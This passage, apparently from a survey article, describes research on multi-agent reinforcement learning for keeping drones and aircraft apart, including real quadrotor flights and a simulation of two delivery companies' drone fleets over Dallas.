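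The team then flew the policies without a filter on up to five Crazyflie quadrotors (small research drones) at once. One layout had three drones and four obstacles made of stacked buckets. These flights show that the method can work outside a simulator, but tests with so few drones can't establish an accident rate for larger fleets.

### Keeping aircraft apart

Aircraft need much larger margins. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) defines a conflict as a predicted breach of the minimum separation and a loss of separation as an actual breach. A near mid-air collision is the most severe event.

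Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, simulated two companies' delivery drones over a suburb of Dallas, where routes merged at two points and crossed at a third. Every three seconds, each drone could slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Each company's drones shared one policy, which the company trained without seeing the other company's policy.

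A drone that came within 100 metres of another lost 1 point, and both were removed from the simulation. Between 100 and 500 metres, the penalty fell gradually from 0.1 to zero. Each completed delivery earned 0.1, so a 1-point penalty cancelled out the reward for ten deliveries.

The two learned policies settled into a pattern that kept the drones safely apart, and they resolved conflicts better than two strong rule-based policies. A learned policy could also interact safely with a rule-based one. But the outcome tended to favour the company whose drones had better performance or equipment, and even with identical drones, one type of policy could gain an advantage over another. Sharifi and colleagues call these outcomes equilibria, a claim that Littman's challenger test could check.

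Sharifi and colleagues mention that Wing, Amazon Prime Air and Zipline already operate delivery drones, but their simulation doesn't show how those companies keep their drones apart. The researchers expect companies to keep such policies private. None of the warehouse, drone or aircraft experiments above documents a learned policy in commercial service, so we can't infer from them which methods operators use today.
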